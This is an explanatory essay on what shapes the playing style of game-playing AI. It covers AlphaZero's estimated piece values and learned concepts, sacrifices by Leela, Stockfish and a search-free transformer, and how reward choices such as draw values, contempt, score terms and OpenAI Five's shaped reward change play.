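In DeepMind's 2018 announcement, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero "seems to place less value on 'material'". If this means that AlphaZero valued the pieces unusually, piece values estimated from its games should differ from the usual ones.

Tomašev and colleagues did this with 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at about one second per move. They fitted a formula that predicts the result from the piece counts alone:

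g = tanh(w·d)

Here d lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side has than the other, plus a constant. The weights w set how much each difference counts, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. Tomašev and colleagues chose the weights that minimized the average of (z − g)², then divided each by the weight of a pawn. They repeated this for the altered rules.

| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
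|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scale | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman's scale (1999) | 1 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may always move two squares | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

For ordinary chess, the estimated piece values are close to the conventional ones. The rook's value is a little high, since most human scales put it between 4.5 and 5.5, but none of the estimates would explain why AlphaZero gives up pieces.

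The value of a piece depends largely on the rules of the game, and AlphaZero learns it from results. The training method was the same for each variant, and only the rules changed. When pawns can move sideways, they become much stronger, and a knight is worth less than two of them. AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns in this variant. That trade loses a point on the usual scale, but it's fair under these rules.

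The conventional piece values are still compatible with the experts' view, because the estimate can't show the kind of difference they describe. It divides each piece's weight by the weight of a pawn, which removes the overall importance of material. Suppose the weights for a pawn and a queen are 0.2 and 1.9. If material mattered half as much to the result, they would be 0.1 and 0.95, and the queen would still be worth 9.5 pawns.

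The piece values are also averages. A pawn can be worth 1 on average and still be worth giving up in a particular position, as in the example above. AlphaZero's own sacrifices make the values harder to interpret, because a side that is behind in material in its games may have given it up on purpose and received something in return. So AlphaZero's piece values are ordinary as far as anyone can measure, and the claim that it values material less is best read as meaning that other features of a position more readily outweigh the material count.

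### Material first, long-term sacrifices later

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) followed the network through a new training run of one million steps. It used *probing*, which tests whether a human concept can be read from the network's internal activity.

A concept here is any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish's evaluation and wrote 116 more. They ran the network on about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each layer produced for each position. For each concept, they fitted a simple formula, the *probe*, that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of a few of these numbers. If the probe also works on positions that weren't used to fit it, the layer contains information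 about the concept. They repeated this for every layer and for many checkpoints to see when and where the information appeared.

Probing alone doesn't show that a concept affects the network's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues also predicted that evaluation, v, from a handful of concepts and tracked each concept's weight during training. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 steps and later. When the researchers used only piece counts, the piece values approached the conventional ones after 128,000 steps. It is reassuring that Tomašev and colleagues found similar values by a different method, since they used the results of AlphaZero's own games rather than the network's evaluations of human games.

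Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, looked at how these changes appeared in play. The researchers had neighbouring checkpoints play each other, and Kramnik studied 100 random games from each pairing before he saw the other results:

| Checkpoints (training steps) | What Kramnik noticed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 against 32,000 | The earlier version judges material crudely and loses pieces in bad exchanges. The later one has a solid grasp of it. |
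| 32,000 against 64,000 | The later version understands king safety better. The earlier one underestimates its attacks and long-term sacrifices. |
| 64,000 against 128,000 | The later version can tell which attacks will work. It sometimes accepts a sacrifice, defends, and wins with the extra material. |

AlphaZero thus learned to keep its pieces before it learned to sacrifice them well, so its sacrifices don't come from a failure to understand material. The last comparison is the most informative because it shows that some sacrifices at 64,000 steps were mistakes that worked only against a weaker version. Self-play seems to have helped both produce and correct this habit, since AlphaZero faced better defenders as it improved.

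These are one expert's impressions, however, and Kramnik described themes without counting sacrifices. Comparing checkpoints also mixes differences in style with differences in skill. In a separate set of games from sharp, tactical openings, the version at 64,000 training steps won 82.3% of its games against the version at 32,000 and lost 4.1%.

McGrath and colleagues discuss several limits of probing. A successful probe shows only a correlation, so the network may contain something that tends to occur with the concept rather than the concept itself. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that a simple formula can't read. For example, Stockfish's measure of material imbalance became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero evaluates imbalances differently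 from Stockfish, but they note that such a drop can also occur when the network has used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a more complicated way. Probing can also find only concepts that people thought to define, and it leaves out the search, which helps decide whether AlphaZero plays a sacrifice.

McGrath and colleagues also compared four training runs that had the same reward, rules and method and differed only in their random numbers. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, Black has two main replies of about equal merit: a knight move, known as the Berlin defence, and a small pawn move. Two of the finished networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move between 85% and 90%. Chance therefore determined which move became each network's strong and stable preference.

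The order in which the network learned its concepts was much more regular, and a second run gave very similar results. AlphaZero's readiness to sacrifice could resemble either case. If strong chess requires it, it should appear in every run, but if it's one of several equally good ways to play, some runs might produce a version that sacrifices less. Counting sacrifices in games from several finished runs would help show which explanation is right.

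## Would a chess program trained differently sacrifice in the same way?

A chess program that never played itself in training and doesn't search during play also gives up material for long-term advantages. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained it to copy Stockfish's evaluations (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). Strong players who looked at its games described a style much like the one experts had found in AlphaZero. This suggests that a program can learn to sacrifice this way without playing itself. But Stockfish had learned partly from a self-play program, and because the new program can't look ahead, some of its sacrifices may be mistakes.

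### Learning from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 then spent 0.05 seconds on each legal move in each position, which produced about 15 billion evaluations. The researchers turned each score, s, measured in hundredths of a pawn, into an estimated chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·s))

A score of one pawn becomes 59%, and three pawns become 75%. The score covers more than material, so a sacrifice can raise it.

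The network that learned to predict these percentages was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with 270 million weights. The program predicted the percentage for every legal move and played the move with the highest. The human games supplied only the positions, because Stockfish rated all the moves, including those no human had played. The only exception to the rule against search was that Stockfish chose the move when the best five all had a winning chance above 99%, because the program sometimes played aimlessly in completely won positions.

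On Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. The two ratings may not be fully comparable, since humans on Lichess mostly play humans and programs mostly play programs. Humans also tend to resign lost positions that the program might have failed to win. Ruoss and colleagues also suspect that other programs punish its tactical mistakes more often.

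Players of National Master level and above, asked to assess the program's style, described an "aggressive enterprising style where it frequently sacrifices material for long-term strategic gain". The program protected its own king but gave up material and time to expose the opponent's. It also advanced pawns at the edge of the board, as AlphaZero did. In one game it correctly gave up a rook for a less valuable piece, and in another it gave up two pawns in a line that Stockfish rated best.

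Other sacrifices were unsound. The program once gave up a knight to expose a human opponent's king, although Stockfish's analysis did not support it. The opponent missed the right defence and blundered six moves later. In another game the program gave up a rook, rated its position as better, and reversed that rating on its next move.

The lack of search could produce such mistakes even if the network rated moves too low as often as too high. Suppose a position offers a quiet move with a 55% chance of winning and ten sacrifices with a 50% chance each. The network rates the quiet move correctly, but its ratings of the sacrifices have independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. There is then an 82% chance that it rates at least one sacrifice above 55%, and so plays an inferior move. A search would correct many of these errors. The errors would favour sacrifices only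 if the network rated them less reliably than quiet moves. This is plausible, but Ruoss and colleagues did not measure it.

The players' comments are therefore good evidence that the program often sacrificed, but weaker evidence that it had learned the same kind of judgement as AlphaZero. Ruoss and colleagues don't report how many sacrifices the program made or how many were sound. They also cite *Game Changer* when they compare the program with recent neural engines, so the comparison started from an existing description of AlphaZero's style. It would have been more convincing if the players hadn't known whose games they were assessing.

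### Self-play data inside Stockfish

Self-play did enter the program's training indirectly. Ruoss and colleagues write that Stockfish's network learned from an earlier Stockfish with human chess heuristics, but they leave out a second source, Leela Chess Zero. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Leela as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that learns by the same self-play method.

Modern versions of Stockfish kept their traditional search but replaced the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. In June 2021 the developers adopted a network trained on Leela's self-play data, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) records. The Leela Chess Zero team confirmed this in *The importance of open data* (2021). For version 14, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish.

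The December 2023 version of Stockfish that supplied Ruoss and colleagues' labels also used Leela's data. When Stockfish's developers announced version 16, they mentioned their "ongoing utilization of Leela's data". By September 2023, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230911-2037* (2023), they had retrained the network with additional Leela data, some of it from that summer.

Ruoss and colleagues' program shows that an agent can acquire a sacrificing style without playing itself, but not that such a style can arise without any self-play. It's hard to say how much Leela's evaluations influenced the program, because Stockfish's network also learned from Stockfish's own evaluations, and Stockfish's search changed the scores before they became labels.

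A cleaner test would use labels from Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero played, which had a hand-written evaluation. If a network trained on those labels sacrificed just as often, self-play data couldn't explain the sacrifices. The code and positions are public, but making new labels would take a lot of computing time. The original labels took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish running without parallel processing.

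### Leela Chess Zero's own style

Leela is the closest thing to an independent repeat of AlphaZero's training, although its later networks have a different design. In 2020, before Stockfish used a neural network to evaluate positions, Leela beat it 52.5–47.5 in a 100-game match, with 17 wins to Stockfish's 12. Sadler analysed the match in *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*.

Leela often gave up pawns for long-term advantages. In one game it gave up a pawn for more space and faster development, and Stockfish became so passive that the game reminded Sadler of the AlphaZero matches. In another, Leela sacrificed several pawns and won. But the habit also lost it points. In game 16, it sacrificed two pawns to avoid a draw, and Stockfish took them and won.

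Leela was less like AlphaZero in how it finished games. Sadler sums up the contrast between Stockfish and Leela as "STOCKFISH mates and LEELA grinds". In seven of the openings, both programs won as White, Stockfish in an average of 62 moves and Leela in 134. In one game where a commentator hoped for an attack in AlphaZero's style, Leela exchanged its best bishop and won slowly.

Stockfish was the more direct attacker in open positions, even though it had neither self-play training nor a learned evaluation. It also repeatedly advanced a pawn deep into the enemy king's position, which Sadler associates with AlphaZero and other neural programs. These are one expert's observations from one match, and the organisers chose the openings. But Sadler co-wrote *Game Changer*, so the differences he found between Leela and AlphaZero are hard to attribute to different observers.

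### A cautious network with a bolder search

Leela's network is more cautious on its own than Leela is when it plays with search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tested the part of the network that suggests moves, without search, on 10,000 puzzles with one clearly best line. The network processes a position in 15 layers, and the researchers switched off the later layers one by one to see which move it would have chosen at each stage.

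Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if an earlier layer chose the correct line but the full network did not. A sacrifice appeared in 57% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved. Here a sacrifice means that the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the solution.

The later layers increasingly favoured moves that made the network's own king safer and reduced the opponent's threats. To test whether this caution caused the errors, the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same adjustment also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, so caution was often right.

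The search that Leela uses in training largely removed this caution. When the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The network's value estimates were also higher for the correct move than for the network's chosen move in 97% of these puzzles, so only its suggested moves were too cautious. Ruoss and colleagues' program chooses moves by their estimated value, which may help explain why it played boldly without search.

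This evidence has limited bearing on AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices, because the puzzles have clear winning solutions, often checkmate, and Sandmann and colleagues made the adjustment in only one network. Still, it shows that self-play doesn't simply give a network a general tendency to sacrifice.

### What the opponent contributes

A sacrifice usually appears in a game only if the opponent allows it. Suppose Stockfish can win a pawn but must face an attack afterwards. If Stockfish rates the pawn above the attack and AlphaZero rates the attack above the pawn, both programs will choose this line, and AlphaZero will sacrifice the pawn. If Stockfish rated the attack as AlphaZero did, it would not take the pawn.

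Stockfish 8 may therefore have made AlphaZero's style more visible. Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation could account for only the kinds of compensation its designers had described. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) makes a similar point about early versions of Stockfish, whose strength was limited by the chess knowledge of their evaluation's designers.

The two programs' evaluations differed in this way in game 61 of Leela's match against Stockfish, when Leela headed for a position with a rook and a bishop against Stockfish's queen. Stockfish evaluated its own side as clearly better or even winning, but Leela evaluated the position as nearly equal. Stockfish could not break through, and the game was drawn.

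In game 95, however, the two programs' evaluations were close. After Leela gave up a pawn to make its pieces more active, Stockfish evaluated its own advantage at 0.66 pawns, and Leela evaluated Stockfish's advantage at 0.70. Leela went on to win, but Stockfish had not overestimated its position any more than Leela had. So an opponent's misjudgement can lead to a sacrifice, but it isn't always the reason for one.

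When AlphaZero plays itself, both sides evaluate positions in the same way. If it sacrificed much more often against Stockfish than against itself, the difference would show how much the opponent contributed to its sacrifices.

### Counting sacrifices across programs

The largest available count is in *The Engine Aggressiveness Score Ratinglist* (2024), for which the computer-chess tester Stefan Pohl compared 16 programs using about 120,000 games. A sacrifice appeared in 23.2% of wins by the November 2024 development version of Stockfish and 21.0% of wins by Stockfish 17. The range for the other 14 programs was 7.8% to 15.1%.

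Modern Stockfish wins with sacrifices unusually often. It was also the strongest program in the list, but among the other 14 programs, strength had little relationship to the share of wins with a sacrifice (the rank correlation is about −0.1, where 0 means no relationship). Learned evaluation doesn't explain Stockfish's high rate either, since nearly all programs at this level used neural networks by 2024. The list doesn't include Leela, so Stockfish can't be compared directly with a self-play program here.

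Two versions of the same program can also differ widely in how often they sacrifice. In *Experimental testrun of Revenge 1.0, testing my EAS-tool*, Pohl reports that Revenge 1.0 sacrificed in 31.2% of its wins and Revenge 3.0 in 13.2%.

Pohl explains in Schröder's forum thread *BoCC* that his tool uses only the moves, the number of pieces and the results. This makes the count easy to repeat, but it doesn't distinguish good sacrifices from bad ones that happened to work. The figures also leave out sacrifices that failed, because they cover only wins.

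The choice of opponents can distort these figures. In the forum thread *Seer 2.0.0* (2022), Connor McMonigle objected that Pohl had tested programs against different groups of opponents. Pohl replied that percentages make the comparison fair even when some programs win more games than others. Using percentages corrects for the number of wins but not for how well the opponents defend.

For example, suppose a program sacrifices in 20 of 100 games. Against good defenders it wins 5 of those games and 20 of the other 80, so 20% of its wins contain a sacrifice. Against weaker defenders it wins 15 of the sacrifice games and still 20 of the others, so the share rises to 43% even though the program sacrificed just as often. This problem would be less serious in a list where all the programs played the same opponents.

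Counts of sacrifices can also miss the long-term ones that made AlphaZero famous. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a chess network that follows written instructions about style, and measures each player's sacrifices, pawns invested and largest material deficit. In one of its example games, White gives up a pawn for faster development and then attacks the king. The automatic summary lists no sacrifices, although White was at one point 2.2 pawns behind. A better measure for AlphaZero would therefore include how long a player stays behind in material.

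### Self-play, learned evaluation and chess itself

The rules of chess make some sacrifices good moves, whoever plays them. Human champions found such moves long before AlphaZero. *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (2021) examined 16 queen sacrifices by Anatoly Karpov, world champion from 1975 to 1985, and found that modern programs ranked his moves best more than 90% of the time. These were well-known sacrifices by an exceptional player, so the figure isn't a success rate for sacrifices in general. The wide range in Pohl's figures suggests that programs can sacrifice at quite different rates and still be strong.

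A learned evaluation probably helps a program find long-term sacrifices, because the program has to calculate less. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that, to match Leela's strength at a fixed setting, Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions with its neural evaluation but 4.1 million with its hand-written one. This fifty-fold difference reflects overall strength, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from judging sacrifices better.

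Self-play was a cause of AlphaZero's style because it produced the program's learned evaluation. But Ruoss and colleagues' program acquired a similar style by copying Stockfish, so self-play probably isn't necessary. It is uncertain whether self-play adds a tendency to sacrifice beyond what a good evaluation produces. Even if it does, it doesn't account for all of AlphaZero's style, because Leela also learned by self-play and often played for a long endgame rather than an attack on the king.

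## How much does the scoring of the final result change the style?

Even when a program learns only from results, someone has to decide what each result is worth. AlphaZero's designers scored a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss, and in Go they gave a win by half a point the same reward as a win by fifty. Several groups have tried other scoring schemes.

### What a draw is worth

Take again the choice between keeping a pawn and giving it up for an attack. Keeping it led to 20% wins, 70% draws and 10% losses, while the sacrifice led to 40%, 40% and 20%. If a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw d, the expected rewards are:

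keep the pawn: 0.10 + 0.7d

sacrifice it: 0.20 + 0.4d

These are equal when d = 1/3. Above that value, the program should keep the pawn.

| Value of a draw, d | Keep the pawn | Sacrifice it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (a draw counts as a loss) | −0.60 | −0.20 | Sacrifice |
| −1/3 (three points for a win, one for a draw) | −0.13 | +0.07 | Sacrifice |
| 0 (ordinary chess) | +0.10 | +0.20 | Sacrifice |
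| 1/3 | +0.33 | +0.33 | Equal |
| 1/2 | +0.45 | +0.40 | Keep |

The value of a draw, d, affects the choice between two moves only if they lead to draws at different rates. If both moves led to a draw 40% of the time, changing d would change their expected rewards by the same amount.

The table also keeps the percentages fixed, but they would probably change if the program trained again with the new scoring. If White gets −1 for a draw in self-play, Black gets +1 and learns to aim for drawn positions. The sacrifice might then win less than 40% of the time, so the new scoring would affect White's choice partly by changing how Black plays.

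### Leela's draw score and contempt

AlphaZero's value is a single number, so it doesn't show how likely a draw is. In February 2019, Leela's developers changed their network to predict wins, draws and losses separately. A year later they added a *draw score*, which can make the search favor or avoid draws. A setting of −1 matches Armageddon chess, where a draw counts as a win for Black.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that the draw score had no big effect on Leela's choice of openings, possibly because the openings it was choosing between had similar chances of a draw. The setting also changed only the search, while the network had learned from games with ordinary scoring. The developers made one test run that played only Armageddon games, but they don't describe its style. They report that Armageddon play suffered because White has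 too little chance of beating a strong program from the starting position.

In 2023 Leela's developers added a different setting, called *contempt*, which specifies how much weaker the opponent is. It changes Leela's estimated chances of each result but not the reward. Suppose an attack would bring 35% wins, 35% draws and 30% losses against an equal opponent. Its value is +0.05, so Leela would choose the quiet move that keeps the pawn, worth +0.10. Against a weaker opponent, the estimates might become 55%, 30% and 15% for the attack and 30%, 65% and 5% for the quiet move. The attack is now worth +0.40 and the quiet move +0.25, so Leela would attack.

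Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, gives the example of an opponent rated 400 points lower on Elo, the usual chess rating scale. With that gap, the stronger player should score about 91%. Sadler writes that Leela sharpens its play to suit the gap. In a series of videos, he called the resulting opening ideas "Crazy Leela". Leela Chess Zero's post *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) recommends the videos and mentions a bug that had weakened contempt in networks with a high draw rate, so early examples may understate the effect.

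Contempt is especially useful when Leela starts without one of its pieces. If the search assumed an equal opponent, it would rate almost every move as losing, which would make the moves hard to rank. If it assumes a weaker opponent, moves that invite mistakes should score higher. For games without a knight, the developers suggested a contempt of 250 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 81% between players who start with equal material. They found Leela's play reasonable even without a rook and a knight, but poor without a bishop. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) later announced a knight-odds version on Lichess.

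This fits the conjecture by Schut and colleagues that AlphaZero rarely complicates a game in the hope that its opponent will make a mistake, because it learned by playing against an equal. But the evidence consists of examples and the developers' impressions, and nobody appears to have counted how often Leela sacrifices at different settings.

### Why Go programs give points away

AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind built before AlphaZero, beat Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin, in May 2017. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

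Suppose a safe move wins 99% of the time by about one point, and an ambitious move wins 97% of the time by about fifteen. If any win scores +1 and any loss −1, the safe move averages 0.98 and the ambitious one 0.94, so the program chooses the safe move, giving up about fourteen points of winning margin for a slightly higher chance of winning.

AlphaGo can also give up points without making its win any safer. Two moves that are certain to win have the same value, even if one wins by twenty points more. AlphaZero could capture its own queen in winning positions for the same reason. A half-point win therefore doesn't show whether AlphaGo gave up points to make the win safer or had no reason to keep them.

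AlphaGo's habit of slow play when ahead can make its strength hard to measure. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and DeepMind had used the number of extra stones to express the difference between versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind's David Silver warned that these figures might not apply to games against humans, according to Andy Okun, who reported from the event in China where Ke Jie played. Professional players suggested that the slow play might be the reason. A version that received three extra stones might give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up.

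AlphaGo also lost points when it was behind. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes how, in the fourth game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo made threats that were easy to refute and only lost it points. A reward for winning alone can't fully explain these moves. It makes a large loss no worse than a small one, but a threat that any strong player will answer doesn't improve the chance of winning. AlphaGo must also have misjudged the threats or found nothing better.

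### Rewarding the margin

An alternative is to reward the final lead in points. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) did this with Leela Zero, an open-source version of DeepMind's self-play Go program. They trained it on a small 9×9 board to predict the score difference instead of the winner, over 1.4 million games against itself.

The new program then lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors. It often had a clear advantage but played aggressively to increase its lead when a narrow win would have been enough. A reward for points encourages this. A certain win by two points is worth 2, while an even chance of winning by twenty or losing by ten is worth 5 on average. If only the win or loss counts, the certain win is worth +1 and the gamble averages 0.

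The program also seemed to avoid giving up a few stones for a better final result. Lack of skill is a more likely cause than the reward, because a sacrifice that improves the final score would also earn a higher reward under the new scoring. The program won 48% of its games against a middling version of SAI, the same group's earlier Go program, and 15.5% against a stronger one.

The researchers also removed the rules that had let Leela Zero pass or resign early, since a program trained to maximize points should keep playing. They adopted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the old one, so winning still influenced which networks were kept. The overreaching is decent evidence that the reward had an effect, because the calculation predicts it, but 15 games against one person aren't enough to tell whether it was a matter of style or weak play.

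SAI kept the ordinary reward for winning. It also learned how a head start in points would change its chance of winning, which gave it an indirect estimate of the margin. *SAI* (2019) proposes using this estimate to make the program choose better moves when it is already winning, so how a program plays the endgame can change without a new training reward.

### KataGo's score term

KataGo keeps winning as the main goal and adds a smaller reward for points. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced this to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. If x is the final lead, KataGo's search maximises the expected value of:

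u(x) = sign(x) + c·(2/π)·arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board and x₀ is the lead the network predicts when the search begins. Wu set the weight c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

The second term always lies between −c and +c, so even the narrowest win is worth more than any loss. The term also changes more slowly as the score moves further from the expected result. On a full board with c = 0.4, five points more than expected add 0.07, while sixty points more add only 0.32. This gives KataGo an incentive to collect easy points, but not to chase a huge win.

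Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10.5 points. A certain win by that margin is worth 1, and a certain win by half a point is worth 0.88. A program rewarded only for winning would value both equally. Because of the score term, KataGo should choose the larger win, even at up to about a 6% risk of losing by half a point.

Wu doesn't measure how much the score term changed KataGo's play. He removed several other parts of the system one at a time, including the network's predictions of the score and of who would own each point on the board. KataGo learned more slowly without those predictions, but that experiment measured strength, not style. KataGo also trained on different board sizes, with extra stones and with unusual head starts in points, so a comparison with AlphaGo can't isolate the score term's effect.

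### Stalemate as a win

A *stalemate* occurs in chess when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. It is normally a draw, but in one variant that Tomašev and colleagues studied, the player who forces it wins. The legal moves and the training were the same as for ordinary chess, so the only deliberate change was to the reward for stalemate.

When stalemate was counted as a win, it ended 37.2% of the AlphaZero games that had a winner. That figure overstates the rule's importance, because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when checkmate was also available and scored the same.

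The variant was among the four least drawish of the ten versions of chess studied, including ordinary chess. Kramnik still considered the effect minor because the weaker side could almost always defend without relying on stalemate. The two findings are compatible because the ranking is based on how likely one variant is to have fewer draws than another, and 10,000 fast games per variant can make even a small difference clear. White's average score, for example, rose only from 51.8% to 53.0% in fast games and from 50.8% to 51.1% at a minute per move.

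Kramnik also saw little change in the opening and middlegame, and the networks' probabilities support this. Over the first ten moves by each side, a typical sequence from the stalemate network was about 12 times less likely under the ordinary network, a difference of only about 12% per move. For the variant without castling, the factor is about half a million. Even the small difference may be partly due to chance, because AlphaZero runs with identical rewards can differ sharply on a single opening move.

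### A reward for playing differently

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, went further and rewarded style directly. They trained ten versions of AlphaZero, or players, inside one network, with an extra input to tell the network which player it was. Player 0 received a reward only for the result. The other nine received a weighted mix of that reward and a bonus for differing from their most similar teammate:

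bonus = (1 − (D/ℓ)³) · φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here φ records where each piece stands after a move and which castling options remain. ψᵢ is the average of φ over the player's games, ψⱼ is the same average for its nearest teammate, and D is the distance between the two averages. If the player has a pawn on a certain square in 60% of its positions and the teammate does in 20%, each position with a pawn there adds 0.4 times the first bracket to the bonus. The bracket shrinks to zero when D reaches the target distance ℓ, and beyond ℓ the bonus becomes a penalty. This stops the players from playing worse just to be different.

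The players developed different habits. One castled later than the others and occasionally on the queen's side, while another tended to place a bishop on the long diagonal beside its king. But the differences shrank when the players searched longer. In 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 simulations, the number used in training, and 1.65 with 100,000.

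The ten players had different styles, yet most were stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero that had trained on the same number of games. Player 0 was the best overall, but player 2 had a slightly better record with White and player 9 with Black. This is direct evidence that chess allows several styles at about the same strength, as one would expect if a reward for winning only partly determines style.

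Player 0 also scored 54.25% against the ordinary AlphaZero, an advantage of about 30 Elo points, although both had the same reward. Playing against varied teammates and sharing a network with them may each have helped. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points, but that choice relied on results from hundreds of earlier games with the same opening.

Zahavy and colleagues had all ten players search each puzzle position, then used the players' own evaluations to pick one answer. With the longest training and search, this method solved about 9% more puzzles than player 0 in one collection of 200 hard positions, less than 2% more in two others, and no more in the remaining two. The ten players did better when a puzzle counted as solved if any of them answered correctly, but choosing that answer in practice would require knowing the solution.

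Another experiment changed the positions AlphaZero practised on but not its reward. A smaller version of AlphaZero solved only 3.64% of a set of positions composed to confuse computers. After it played training games from those positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96.23%. When it practised on one such position and was then tested on variations of another, it solved only 11.76%. The positions a program trains on can therefore greatly affect its play, even when the scoring stays the same.

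### Which of these isolate the reward?

| Comparison | Change to the reward | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Stalemate variant and ordinary chess | Stalemate counts as a win | Only chance differences between training runs |
| Leela with and without a draw score | Value of a draw, during search only | Nothing, but the network had learned with ordinary scoring |
| Leela with and without contempt | None | The assumed strength of the opponent |
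| Leela Zero Score and SAI | Points instead of wins | Passing and resignation rules, network, strength |
| KataGo and AlphaGo | Added score term | Much of the training method |
| Zahavy and colleagues' players 1–9 and player 0 | Added bonus for unusual positions | The player's label and the mix of opponents |

The stalemate variant is the cleanest test of training with a different reward, and it had little effect on style outside the endgame. But it changed the value of only one kind of draw, which strong players rarely need. Changing the value of every draw could have a larger effect.

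One could test this by training several copies of AlphaZero with a draw worth −1/2 to White and +1/2 to Black, and several more with ordinary scoring. If the reward for a draw affects sacrifices as the pawn example suggests, White should sacrifice more often under the new scoring and Black less often. Using opponents saved from the ordinary runs would prevent opponents' adaptation to the new scoring from affecting the result.

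## What did OpenAI Five's reward pay for, and how much did winning count?

Berner and colleagues wanted OpenAI Five to beat professional players as often as possible, but winning was one of 21 entries in its shaped reward. Early in training, a win ten minutes away counted for almost nothing. By the end of training, it counted for more than most single events, though a few hundred gold could still outweigh a win further away.

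### The reward table

These were the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Change in the ancient's health | 5 for all of its health | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
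| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | That hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | That hero |
| Change in health | 2 for all of the hero's health | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Last hit on a creep | −0.16 | That hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | That hero |

*Barracks* are buildings near the ancient, and destroying them makes the attacking team's creeps stronger. The team receives two-thirds of the reward for a barracks or tower gradually as the building loses health, and the last third when it is destroyed. A team that removes half of a barracks' health and retreats has earned 2 of the 6 points.

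OpenAI still rewarded kills and last hits overall, despite their negative entries. A kill also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and the negative entry keeps the total from becoming too large. For example, if a kill brings 300 gold and 300 experience, the hero receives 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, minus 0.6 for the kill, which leaves 1.8. A last hit earns about 0.4 in total and would earn about 0.56 without its negative entry.

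At the start of each training game, OpenAI randomly assigned every hero to certain lanes, and a hero lost 0.15 points for each second it strayed from them. A hero that spent a minute in the wrong lane early in the game therefore lost 9 points, more than the reward for winning. According to OpenAI's June 2018 account, this penalty ended at a random time in each game and applied only in training.

### Rewards relative to the other team and the clock

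During training, OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. A win therefore gave the winners +5 and the losers −5. When a hero died, its team's average fell by 0.2, so each opponent gained 0.2.

OpenAI subtracted the other team's reward to keep the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain at once. Without the subtraction, if the teams avoided each other and every hero collected 500 gold, all ten heroes would get 3 points, and in self-play the two copies of the agent could learn to keep avoiding each other. With the subtraction, they would get nothing, because a team is rewarded only for gaining more than the other team.

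Berner and colleagues also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the number of minutes since the game began. Heroes grow so strong that a hero that struggled to kill one creep early on can later kill many with one stroke. Without this correction, most of the reward would come late in the game, and the agent would learn little about the beginning. Taking a barracks at 30 minutes is worth 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3 points, while winning at 30 minutes is still worth 5.

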